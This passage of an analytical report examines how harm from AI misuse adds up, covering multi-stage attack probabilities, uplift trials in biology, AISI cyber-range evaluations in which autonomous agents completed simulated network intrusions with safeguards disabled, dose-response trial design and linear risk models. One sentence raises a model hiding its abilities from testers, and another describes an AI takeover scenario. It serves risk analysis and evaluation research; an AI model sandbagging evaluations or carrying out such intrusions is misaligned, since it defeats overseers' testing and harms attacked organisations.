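The stages of a project are *complementary* if failure at any one of them ruins the whole. The chance of overall success is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

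where each p is the chance of completing one stage after completing all the earlier ones. Suppose a harmful project has five stages and a person working without AI has a 50% chance at each. The overall chance is 0.5^5, or 3.1%. If AI raises the chance at every stage to 70%, the overall chance is 0.7^5, or 16.8%.

| Stages at which AI helps | Chance of overall success | Percentage points added by the latest stage |
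|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | |
| 1 | 4.4% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 1.75 |
| 3 | 8.6% | 2.45 |
| 4 | 12.0% | 3.43 |
| 5 | 16.8% | 4.80 |

Help with one stage raises the overall chance of success by 1.25 percentage points, so five such gains add up to 6.25 points. Help with all five stages raises it by 13.7 points, about 2.2 times as much. Each stage helped multiplies the overall chance by 1.4 (70% divided by 50%), so each one adds more points than the one before. The chance of success is therefore convex in the number of stages helped.

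Further answers about the same stage usually bring diminishing returns. Suppose each answer halves the chance of failure at its stage. One answer per stage raises the overall chance of success from 3.1% to 24%, a second raises it to 51% and a third to 72%. The gains are 21, 28 and 21 percentage points, so the curve is S-shaped.

A stage that AI can't help with limits the whole project's chance of success. If four stages become certain to succeed and the fifth stays at 5%, the overall chance is 5%.

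Anterola and colleagues use this product to model cyberattacks. The formula is exact because each p is the chance of success given success at the earlier stages, but they ignore correlation between stages when they estimate the values. Suppose half of all attackers have a 90% chance of success at each of five stages and the other half have a 10% chance. A researcher who tested each stage separately, on a new group of attackers each time, would measure 50% at every stage and predict 3.1% overall. The true average is 29.5%, because the skilled half succeed 59% of the time.

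### Routes that can replace one another

Sometimes a person needs only one of several routes to work. If two independent routes succeed with probabilities p and q, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Anterola and colleagues use this formula for the different ways an attacker might first get into a network. If each route has a 40% chance, the chance that at least one works is 64%, so the second route adds 24 percentage points, compared with 40 for the first.

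Sources of help can also replace one another. A chatbot's explanation adds less for someone who already has a good textbook, and nothing if the two contain the same facts. Most projects have several stages that must all succeed, and several possible sources of help at each stage.

### People working with and without AI

*Uplift* is how much better people do with AI than without it. With the models of 2025, it was already large for biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Some novices could use several leading models, and others could use only the internet. Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

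The exception was a test set on which people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. Participants had received the published paper that contained most of what they needed, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left little for AI to add. The result fits the expectation that AI helps less when people have other sources, although some models' refusals to answer and the participants' incomplete instructions may also have contributed.

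None of this involved physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without AI for eight weeks. The novices attempted five tasks that together represent the skills needed to produce a virus. The main outcome was whether they completed a sequence of three of those tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%).

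AI did seem to help with parts of the work. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step with AI than without it. In a model that pooled all the data, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

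If AI had made success 1.4 times as likely at each of the three tasks, given success at the others, it would have multiplied the chance of completing all three by 2.7. The measured ratio was 0.79, but with only nine completions, the margin of error runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. Its result is therefore weak evidence against a multiplying effect, and no evidence that AI makes novices worse at these tasks.

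A bottleneck could also explain the result. AI helped most clearly with a task that 55% of participants completed without it and 69% completed with it. Models often gave wrong answers about a harder task, and few people in either group completed it. Help with an easy stage doesn't let someone finish if they then fail at a hard one. It also adds little for people skilled enough to pass the hard stage, because they would probably have passed the easy one anyway.

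Heavier AI users did no better at the easier task than lighter users. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. However, participants chose how much to use AI, and someone whose experiment keeps failing has more reason to ask questions. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The models in both studies are now old, and the laboratory trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project. Its completion rates are therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model. But its design is the right one for complementary stages, because researchers who measured only single tasks would have to guess how the gains combine.

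### Cyberattacks and computing power

AI agents can attempt every stage of a simulated cyberattack, so researchers can vary how much help an attack receives by changing the amount of computation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures computation in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

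This curve is concave. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. The first 2 million tokens add 2.5 percentage points per million, and the remaining 48 million add about half a point per million. Splitting the 50 million tokens into 25 separate runs of 2 million each would produce 1.25 successes on average, compared with 0.3 from one long run.

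Those 25 short runs would succeed mostly at easy tasks. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's tests only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. One of AISI's hardest tests at the time was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so 25 separate runs of 2 million tokens each would not have completed it either.

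A single long task can thus have a threshold even though average success across many tasks rises smoothly. AISI found that the computation an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so each larger computation budget lets agents complete another group of longer tasks.

Other tests also show diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four agent systems between 100,000 and 100 million tokens on four benchmarks. Their solutions kept improving, but at larger budgets each doubling brought a smaller gain than the one before. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), extra spending raised success on offensive security tasks, though unevenly. On a set of defensive tasks, the model with the highest score spent less than some of the others. More computation seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On a test of health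 advice, every model in AISI's study stopped improving within its usual budget.

The number of steps a model completes can be a misleading measure of how close it is to completing an attack. In results collected by Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and finished none of its ten runs. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of ten, as AISI reported in April 2026. A later version finished six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If the damage comes only at the end, Opus 4.6 would have done none, while the early Mythos Preview, which averaged only six more steps, would have done damage in three of its ten runs.

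Such jumps can be abrupt when every step of an attack must succeed, because a modest improvement at each step can then look like a new ability. If an attack has 32 such steps, an agent that is 90% reliable at each one completes the attack 3% of the time. At 98% reliability it succeeds 52% of the time, and at 99.5% it succeeds 85% of the time.

The latest results show a larger jump. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence.

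Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access than intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### A hundred answers to one person, or one each to a hundred

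If stages are complementary, a hundred answers should do more harm when one person gets them all than when a hundred people get one each. For example, someone who knows none of the digits of a four-digit lock and has one try succeeds one time in 10,000, and each digit they learn multiplies that chance by ten. Every digit carries the same amount of information, but the first adds 0.09 percentage points to the chance of success and the last adds 90. Four people who each know one digit, and don't talk to one another, can expect only 0.004 successes between them.

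*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves that the harmful information in several answers is at most the sum of the limits on each answer, plus a term for the dependence between them. If that term is zero, the information grows at most in proportion to the number of answers, but the chance of success can still grow faster, as the lock example shows. Limiting the information in each answer is therefore not enough to keep harm proportional to exposure.

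A person who collects a hundred related answers is also more likely to have a harmful project in mind than someone who asks one question, and a count of answers doesn't reflect this difference.

However, a hundred people have a hundred chances to succeed, while one person working on one project has only one. The table compares the two cases for a five-stage project. It assumes that everyone is attempting the project, that a single answer raises a person's chance of success at one stage by 20 percentage points, and that a hundred answers raise one person's chance at every stage to 90%.

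| Chance at each stage without AI | Extra successes from one answer each to 100 people | Extra successes from 100 answers to one person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.002 | 0.59 |

Spreading the answers and concentrating them do equal harm when the chance of success at each stage without AI is about 41%. Spreading them does more harm when many people could nearly manage the project alone, while concentrating them does more when the project is almost impossible without help, about 300 times as much in the last row. If only one in a hundred of those who receive a single answer is attempting the project, the figures in the middle column fall by a factor of 100, and concentrating the answers does more harm in every row.

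The last column is too high if the determined person could have found the same help elsewhere. In 2025, models that anyone can download lagged the leading ones by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests, and the gap later narrowed. A refusal by the leading service may therefore only delay a patient person. This argument is weaker just after a large advance, when nothing else offers comparable help.

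Heavy use is also easier to notice, as are repeated attempts at a refused request. Account bans are especially useful when the stages are complementary, because the last pieces of help add the most. In the five-stage example, banning someone after three stages withholds 40% of the help but prevents 60% of the increase in the chance of success. Bans help less if each answer looks harmless on its own, or if the person can get the remaining help from another company.

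AI can make attackers both more capable and more numerous. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. They found that AI increased risk through all four, and that none was the main cause across the nine models. They advise against relying on the exact numbers, which come from experts and from language models imitating experts. Because the factors multiply, raising each by 20% would increase expected harm by 107%, compared with 80% if the effects added up.

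Comparing a hundred answers with one makes sense only if each answer covers a small part of a project. In the Zero Energy test, the models received only a goal, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically reached it in about 15 hours for $168. If an agent can complete every stage after a single request, a hundred people who make one request each all get help with the whole project. Expected harm then grows in proportion to the number of people, and requests per person no longer measure how much help each person has had.

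## How an evaluation can tell a curve from a straight line

Suppose a trial finds that people who never use a chatbot score 2 on a scale of harm, and people who have 20 conversations with it score 12. A straight line fits any two results, so this trial can't show whether harm rises in a straight line or a curve. Adding a third group that has ten conversations would test this. A score of 7 would fit a straight line, a score of 4 would mean harm is convex, and a score of 10 would mean it is concave.

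### What a test for curvature needs

Three doses are enough to detect a curve but not to identify what kind it is. Scores of 2, 4 and 12 fit a smooth curve, but they also fit a threshold at 7.5 conversations with a straight rise after it. Testing too narrow a range of doses can also hide a curve. *Low-level toxicity of chemicals*, an essay on toxicology, suggests that many studies missed a flattening curve for this reason or because they didn't test for one.

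The experimenter has to assign the doses, preferably at random, and make sure people receive them. Before their trial of warm and cold chatbots, Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the model, midway through a conversation, to act more like a friend or a tool. Models whose manner was set by written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The model with altered internal activity shifted by less than 0.25, so participants could not easily change their own dose. Abstinence from AI is harder to enforce. Among people who finished the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 81% of those told to avoid AI for 14 days fully complied, compared with 92% of those told to avoid it for one day.

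Researchers also need each person's dose and outcome, and many people at the high doses, which are rare in ordinary use.

Detecting a curve takes far more people than detecting harm. Suppose three equal groups have 0, 10 and 20 conversations, and harm grows with the square of that number. The middle group then has a quarter of the top group's extra harm, where a straight line would give it half. The gap to detect is therefore a quarter of the full effect, but the random error in measuring it is only 13% smaller than in measuring the full effect. The number of people needed is proportional to the square of error divided by effect, so the trial needs 12 times as many (16 × 0.75). If 400 people per group are just enough to show that 20 conversations do harm, showing that the harm curves upward takes 4,800 per group.

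### Four designs compared

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares chat logs, controlled studies and simulations on realism, control, cost and ethics. The table makes a similar comparison for dose-response curves and adds tests of single outputs.

| Design | What it can identify | Cost | Main bias | A question it cannot answer |
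|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of single outputs | How often a model gives a bad reply to a given message | Low | Testers choose the messages, which have no history | Does the tenth bad reply hurt someone more than the first? |
| Long simulated conversations | Whether the failure rate changes with length | Low to moderate | Simulated users behave differently from people | Does anybody come to harm? |
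| Analysis of usage logs | How many exposures each person has, and how use changes | Low for the company, but outsiders rarely get access | Heavy users differ from light ones, and some people leave | Would heavy users have been as badly off without the chatbot? |
| Randomised trials over weeks | Whether a dose causes harm and, with three or more doses, the shape of the curve | High | Volunteers may be unusual, and some drop out | How common are very rare harms? |

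Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour plus bonuses. If each of 20 sessions took 15 minutes (an assumption), basic pay for 2,000 people would come to £120,000. Researchers would learn almost nothing about rare harms even from a trial of that size. If a month of daily use triggered psychosis in one person in 10,000, there would be 0.2 cases on average in the trial. Logs cover enough people to include such cases, but researchers would have to link the logs to surveys or medical records to learn what happened to the users.

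### Errors that create or hide a curve

A curve can appear even when a chatbot does no harm. Suppose that before anyone opens the app, future light users score 30 for loneliness, future moderate users 35 and future heavy users 60. If the chatbot changes nothing, a survey a month later will find the same curve. Li and colleagues raise this problem about the link between heavier use and worse outcomes in the month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. In their updated report, Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of the conditions they had assigned. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain changes over the month.

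Another error arises when people who are harmed stop using the system. Suppose each month of use adds 1 point of distress for 80% of users and 5 points for the other 20%, and anyone who reaches 10 points quits. Average distress is 1.8 points after one month and 3.6 after two. The sensitive users then quit, and the average among those who remain after three months is 3.0. Comparing two-month users with three-month users would suggest that distress falls with use, even though it rose in a straight line for every user.

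Workplace studies often have this problem. *Decrements in lung function and respiratory abnormalities*, a study of coffee production workers, found worse lung function in workers with one to ten years in the job than in those with less than one year, but better lung function again in those with more than ten. The probable reason is that the workers least susceptible to an exposure stay longest and accumulate the most of it, as *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* explains. One analysis of AI companions by Zhang and colleagues likewise covers only people who were still using chatbots a year later. Recruitment can have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

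An average can also be straight when individual curves bend in opposite directions. If one person's harm after 0, 10 and 20 conversations is 0, 1 and 4, and another's is 0, 3 and 4, their average is 0, 2 and 4. A trial that gives each person one dose can't reveal this because it provides only one point on each person's curve. Measuring people repeatedly as their exposure increases helps, though other things in their lives change too. Li and colleagues cite research that found social media use was associated with better momentary well-being in some adolescents and worse in others.

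A questionnaire with a maximum score can make harm look concave. If true harm at four equally spaced doses is 40, 70, 100 and 130, a scale that stops at 100 gives 40, 70, 100 and 100. Researchers can detect this by counting how many people chose the top score. Uneven steps between scores are harder to detect. If it takes more added dependence to move someone from 6 to 7 than from 2 to 3, proportional harm will again look concave. Outcomes with natural units, such as days off work or dollars lost, avoid this problem. Uneven steps also can't produce a rise followed by a fall, like the one Kirk and colleagues found for warmth.

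Several curves may fit even good data. In *Risk Estimation with Epidemiologic Data When Response Attenuates at High-Exposure Levels*, Steenland, Seals and colleagues (2011) studied breast cancer in 5,138 women who had sterilized medical supplies with ethylene oxide gas. Five formulas fitted the data reasonably well, but they gave very different estimates of the lifelong exposure that would add a 1% risk. The straight line put it at 0.04 parts per million and a logarithmic curve at 0.00005 parts per million, which is 800 times lower. Those exposures were mostly far below what the women had experienced, so the choice of formula determined the estimate.

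### Assessing whole histories of use

Li and colleagues argue that safety assessments should follow how people's use of a system develops over time. They say that assessors who concentrate on single outputs, identifiable incidents or vivid catastrophes underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, and they call this "trajectory neglect". In their hypothetical example, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts, and the user finds it harder to consider any others.

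*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, manipulation, security breaches, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Harm is then sharply convex, because the last disruption does far more damage than it would have done at the start. The paper illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040 and does not estimate the thresholds for collapse. A randomised trial of individual users couldn't find them, because people in every group live under the same institutions.

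Li and colleagues also apply the idea to changes in individual users, which researchers can measure. They concede that repeated use isn't harmful in itself, since repetition can help people learn and good advice often changes what people believe or do. Evaluators should therefore name an adverse outcome and examine whether use of the system causes it. Li and colleagues suggest finding out how a system behaves over time by varying the order in which a user discloses things, the pauses between sessions, the memory settings, and whether the user disagrees.

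They acknowledge the main objection, that such studies are expensive and could delay useful products. They reply that the evidence required should depend on the product, and that a permanent personal adviser should need much more than a tool that does one isolated task. They also warn that looking for harmful patterns can mean storing sensitive conversations, which is itself a risk.

The argument is a convincing reason not to treat acceptable single replies as proof that months of use are safe. It doesn't establish that harm is convex, because testers who look only for unacceptable replies would also miss a harm that grows by the same small amount with every conversation.

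### How far simulated users can stand in for people

Exposing vulnerable people to months of potentially harmful replies would be unethical, so researchers often simulate the users. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) began with 18 reported cases in which chatbots had contributed to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. GPT-5 turned these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, genders and incomes. It then wrote each user's messages, following clinical models of how the condition worsens. Four models replied, and GPT-5-mini classified 37% of the replies as making further harm more likely.

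GPT-5 wrote the simulated user's messages in advance, so they stay the same whether the model's replies are calming or inflammatory. The judge was given a description of the scenario but not the earlier conversation, so it could not take into account that a reply was the thirtieth to endorse the same delusion. The test therefore measures how models respond to increasingly alarming messages, but can't show harm building up through the exchange.

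The results by stage from Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also show how a change in the mix of cases can alter a curve's shape. Among replies that weren't neutral, the share that helped rose from 52% at the first stage of a crisis to 65% at the fourth, then fell to 49% at the fifth. The researchers interpret the fall as a severe loss of safety in extreme crises. But only the homicide scenarios had a fifth stage, and just 45% of replies to them helped across all stages. Much of the fall may therefore be due to the absence of other scenarios at the fifth stage, although one model did markedly worse there than in homicide scenarios overall.

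*Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 30 simulated users based on 40 real cases. They react to each reply, but the paper cautions that they can't reproduce "the full nonlinear dynamics of real distress", which a test for curvature would need. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) ends each simulated conversation at the first safety failure or after ten turns, so it can't show what a second failure would add.

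Direct comparisons with people show where simulations go wrong. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers dealing with the same AI agent. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76, while people compared with one another scored 93. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course where people would have objected. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. For mental health, realism is hard even to define. *VERA-MH* (2026) points out that therapy transcripts are a poor standard because people talk to chatbots more directly.

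*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable and concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. The disagreement is partly about what the simulations are for. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) finds them useful for suggesting what might go wrong but unreliable for estimating the size of an effect. They can even get its direction wrong. Real people disclose more when they have explicit control over their information, but some simulated users disclosed less.

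Simulated users can therefore help measure how a model's replies change over a long conversation, if researchers check them against real users. They can't be used to measure the harm those replies cause, which a dose-response curve also requires, because simulated users can't be harmed. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues suggest combining the methods: once an experiment with people has linked a model behaviour to harm, testers can look for that behaviour cheaply.

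### A trial for emotional dependence

Emotional dependence on a chatbot would be a suitable harm for such an experiment. Suppose researchers define it as feeling distressed without the chatbot and turning down other company to use it. They randomly assign 4,000 adults to have 0, 10, 20 or 30 ten-minute conversations over 30 days. On days without a conversation, participants play word games for ten minutes, so everyone spends the same amount of time. People can keep to such a schedule. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, both the chatbot group and the word-game group completed their daily task on about 6.6 days a week.

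A questionnaire measures dependence before the trial, every week during it, and one week and two months after it ends. The main outcome is the result one week after the trial ends. Participants also record how many hours they spend with other people, a second outcome in natural units.

The trial's safety rules protect participants, but they also affect the curve. The trial excludes people with recent psychosis or suicidal thoughts. Every conversation has a button for reporting harm. The trial by Kirk and colleagues also had one, and people used it only for technical problems. If someone reports suicidal thoughts or becomes much more depressed, their conversations stop and a clinician contacts them. An independent board ends the conversations for a whole group if serious harm is clearly more common in that group than among people who only play word games.

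Anyone who stops early still answers the later questionnaires, and the researchers count them in their original group. Excluding them would remove the people worst affected and make the curve look flatter at high doses. Stopping early also reduces their dose, so the researchers report the number of safety stops in each group as a separate result.

Suppose 30 conversations raise dependence by 0.4 standard deviations. If harm is proportional to the number of conversations, the two middle groups, with 10 and 20 conversations, will show increases of 0.13 and 0.27, an average of 0.20. If harm grows with the square of that number, they will show increases of 0.04 and 0.18, an average of 0.11. If 1,000 people in each group complete the trial, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting that curve.

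To support a straight line, the researchers would need a clear rise in dependence between 0 and 30 conversations, and a 90% confidence interval showing that the average of the middle groups lies within 0.09 standard deviations of the line, which is close enough to rule out the squared curve. Failing to find a curve would not be enough, because a small or careless trial would also fail to find one. Each middle group would also need its own check, because if all the harm appeared at the fifteenth conversation, the middle groups' increases would be 0 and 0.4, and their average would fall exactly on the line. A result that passed these checks would justify proportional estimates for up to 30 short conversations a month, the highest dose in the trial.

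## Testing linear aggregation premise by premise

For most harms, nobody has run a trial that compares several levels of exposure, and for some, such as attacks on power grids, nobody could run one. Analysts who need a figure therefore multiply the quantities they can estimate. Two published models of AI misuse illustrate this method and the premises it depends on.

### Two models of misuse

In their general methodology, Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. For each scenario, they estimate the same four factors as in their cyberattack models. For example, a hundred attackers who each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, would cause $20 million of expected harm a year.

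Experts first estimate these quantities for a world without AI. They then estimate them for AI systems of increasing ability, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from these ranges and multiplies the values together. The spread of the results shows how uncertain expected harm is, given the uncertainty about each quantity.

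Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, but they expect it to work for biological weapons, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. They do not claim that it covers diffuse harms that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Of the risks they expect it to cover, manipulation looks the hardest to fit, because one person may hear from the same persuasive system hundreds of times, and the hundredth attempt may work better or worse than the first.

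Anterola and colleagues estimate annual harm as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance of success and h the harm per success. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, divide this among ten types of attack, and estimate what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add. The table shows four of the ten types.

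| Type of attack | Additional attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Additional harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking people into revealing passwords (phishing) | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Locking a large company's files for ransom | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Attacking many firms through a shared supplier | 35 | 1% | $500 million | $175 million |
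| Compromising systems on a national scale | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $2.4 million |

The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through its developer's service. Anterola and colleagues multiply this harm by a factor for how openly the developer releases the model. The factor is 2 if anyone can download the model, and about a half if the service has safety filters. If only vetted customers have access, it ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals to 0.09 for state hackers, who can more easily pose as legitimate customers. This brings the yearly total to $135.8 billion for a downloadable model and $0.32 billion for vetted access. They stress that the factors, like most of the other inputs, are their own assumptions rather than measurements.

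Murray and colleagues estimate the chance that each step in an attack succeeds, given success at the previous step. They note that they treat alternative routes as independent and leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although they expect more people to attempt an attack when the odds are better.

Anterola and colleagues add up the ten types as if they were separate, although stolen passwords can be the first stage of a ransom attack. They treat additional attempts as a fraction of existing ones, and warn that this could be far too low if AI systems launch attacks by themselves at machine speed. They also leave out AI's help to defenders. If that help cancelled three-quarters of the additional harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

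### The premises

The argument for linear aggregation has four premises:

1. The chance of success stays the same as the number of attempts grows.
2. Each success does the same harm, however many others there are.
3. It does not matter who is exposed.
4. Expected harm is the right summary for the decision at hand.

Together, the premises about success, harm and people imply that doubling exposure doubles expected harm. The premise about the summary concerns what anyone should do with that result.

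### Whether success rates stay constant

A constant success rate is plausible when new attempts resemble the old ones and have separate targets. A fraudster who buys a second list of addresses from the same source can expect about as many victims from it as from the first.

If defenders learn from each attack, the success rate falls as attempts increase, and an estimate that assumes proportional harm is too high. In their paper on cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues leave out most of this response because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do.

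The estimate is also too high if newcomers are less skilled. To account for this, Anterola and colleagues assume that existing attackers succeed 20% of the time when they use undiscovered software flaws against well-defended organizations, but that the newcomers AI attracts succeed only 1% of the time. Applying the 20% rate to the newcomers' attempts would raise the estimate of additional harm from $62.5 million to $1.25 billion.

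A linear estimate of harm is too low when attackers share a method that works, when there are more attempts than investigators can handle, or when a chatbot's failure rate rises during a long conversation.

Harm also depends on how often existing attackers succeed. For the six most common types of attack, Anterola and colleagues assume that attempts made with AI succeed more often than existing ones, but they apply the higher rate only to the additional attempts. If existing attackers used the same AI and reached the same rates, they would add another $96.5 billion of harm, bringing the total to $164.4 billion. A multiplier on volume would not capture this increase because these attackers make no more attempts than before.

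### Whether each success does the same harm

Harm per success probably stays constant when victims are unconnected and do not compete for help, as with patients in different cities who receive wrong drug doses. Anterola and colleagues hold harm per success fixed in their main calculation, although their general formula allows it to change.

Later successes sometimes do less harm than earlier ones. A thief gains little from stealing a password that other thieves already have, and habituation can weaken a chatbot's effect on someone who uses it every day. Multiplying the average harm from the first few cases by the total number of cases then gives too high an estimate.

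Later successes can also do more harm than earlier ones. If a ransomware attack closes one hospital, ambulances can go to the next one, but they may have nowhere to go if attacks close five hospitals in the same city. An estimate based on isolated attacks would be too low. The same is true when a project needs several pieces of help and works only once it has the last one.

These effects can occur together. A second theft of the same customer records may be nearly worthless to the thieves but drive away customers who have now read about two thefts. Whether a linear estimate is too high or too low depends on which harm the analyst is counting.

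### Whether it matters who is exposed

Who is exposed makes no difference to total harm if dose-response curves are straight and heavily exposed people are no more vulnerable than others. Otherwise, an estimate based on averages can be too high or too low, as in the earlier examples of uneven exposure.

Analysts can deal with many differences by making a separate estimate for each group, or stratum, and adding the results. Anterola and colleagues' baseline has about 10.5 million successful attacks a year, which do about $47,700 of harm each on average. AI adds about 2.36 million successes. Multiplying these added successes by the average harm gives $112.6 billion, which is 66% more than the $67.9 billion from separate estimates for the ten types of attack. The single average is too high because AI adds proportionately more of the less harmful attacks, such as phishing, than of the more harmful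 ones.

Strata can work even when harm doesn't grow in proportion to exposure. An analyst who estimates harm separately for people with one, ten and a hundred exposures is approximating a dose-response curve in steps. The total will be right as long as each group's estimate is right, and it will stay right if the analyst updates the size of each group as people's use changes.

However, more strata need more data. Ten types of attack with three quantities each require 30 numbers, and Anterola and colleagues chose theirs so that the harms would add up to $500 billion. They acknowledge that the large share from common attacks is therefore a modelling choice, not a finding. Their strata separate small companies from large ones for ransom attacks but do not separate phishing victims, so a $10,000 phishing loss counts the same for a pensioner as for a bank.

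Estimating harm separately for each group and adding the results gives the wrong total when what happens in one group changes the harm in another. For example, separate estimates for each hospital would not show that closing all of them does more harm than the sum of the harms from closing each one alone.

### Correlation and extreme outcomes

The rule that averages add up whether or not events are independent can be written as

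E[X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ] = E[X₁] + E[X₂] + … + E[Xₙ]

Suppose each of 1,000 companies has a 1% chance of a data breach in a given year, and each breach costs $1 million. The table compares companies with separate weaknesses to companies that all depend on the same software, so one flaw exposes them all.

| Source of the risk | Expected breaches | Chance of a year with none | Chance of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
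| Separate flaws | 10 | 0.004% | practically zero |
| About half separate flaws, half a shared one | 10 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| One shared flaw | 10 | 99% | 1% |

The expected loss is $10 million in every row, but with one shared flaw there is a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. An analyst who wrongly assumed the flaws were separate would get the average right but dismiss the possibility of even a $100 million year.

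Weak correlation is enough to matter when there are many possible victims. If any two of n companies have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number of breaches is

√[n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)]

With 1,000 companies and p at 1%, this is 3.1 breaches if ρ is zero and 10.4 if ρ is only 0.01.

Correlation therefore distorts estimates of extreme outcomes but doesn't change the average unless it links the quantities being multiplied. Suppose a new AI system is equally likely to be weak, leading to 1,000 attempts with a 2% success rate, or strong, leading to 3,000 attempts with a 6% success rate. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 80 successes, but the expected number is 100. Murray and colleagues leave out this link. They partly make up for it by drawing every quantity in a simulated case from the same expert, so an expert who expects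 AI to help attackers a lot can raise all the quantities together.

Correlation also raises the average loss when harm is convex. If a shortage of repair firms doubles the cost per breach in any year with 100 or more breaches, the expected loss stays at $10 million with separate flaws but rises to $20 million with one shared flaw.

An error in testing can also act as a common cause. If a model hides its abilities, or testers fail to bring them out, every estimate based on the tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues think the probability of this would outweigh every other parameter if they included it.

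A simulation can miss the extremes. Murray and colleagues' simulations vary the estimates of average harm, but not the harm in each year. Suppose everyone agrees that an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do $200 billion of damage. Expected harm is then $2 billion a year, and the simulation would give a 100% probability that it exceeds $1 billion, even though 99% of years would have no damage.

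Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when rare disasters account for much of the harm, and recommend modelling them separately. In the paper on cyberattacks, they add that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount to the average harm. An insurer with many unrelated policies can plan around the average, but a hospital that would close after one large loss needs to know how likely that loss is.

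### Annual totals and single incidents

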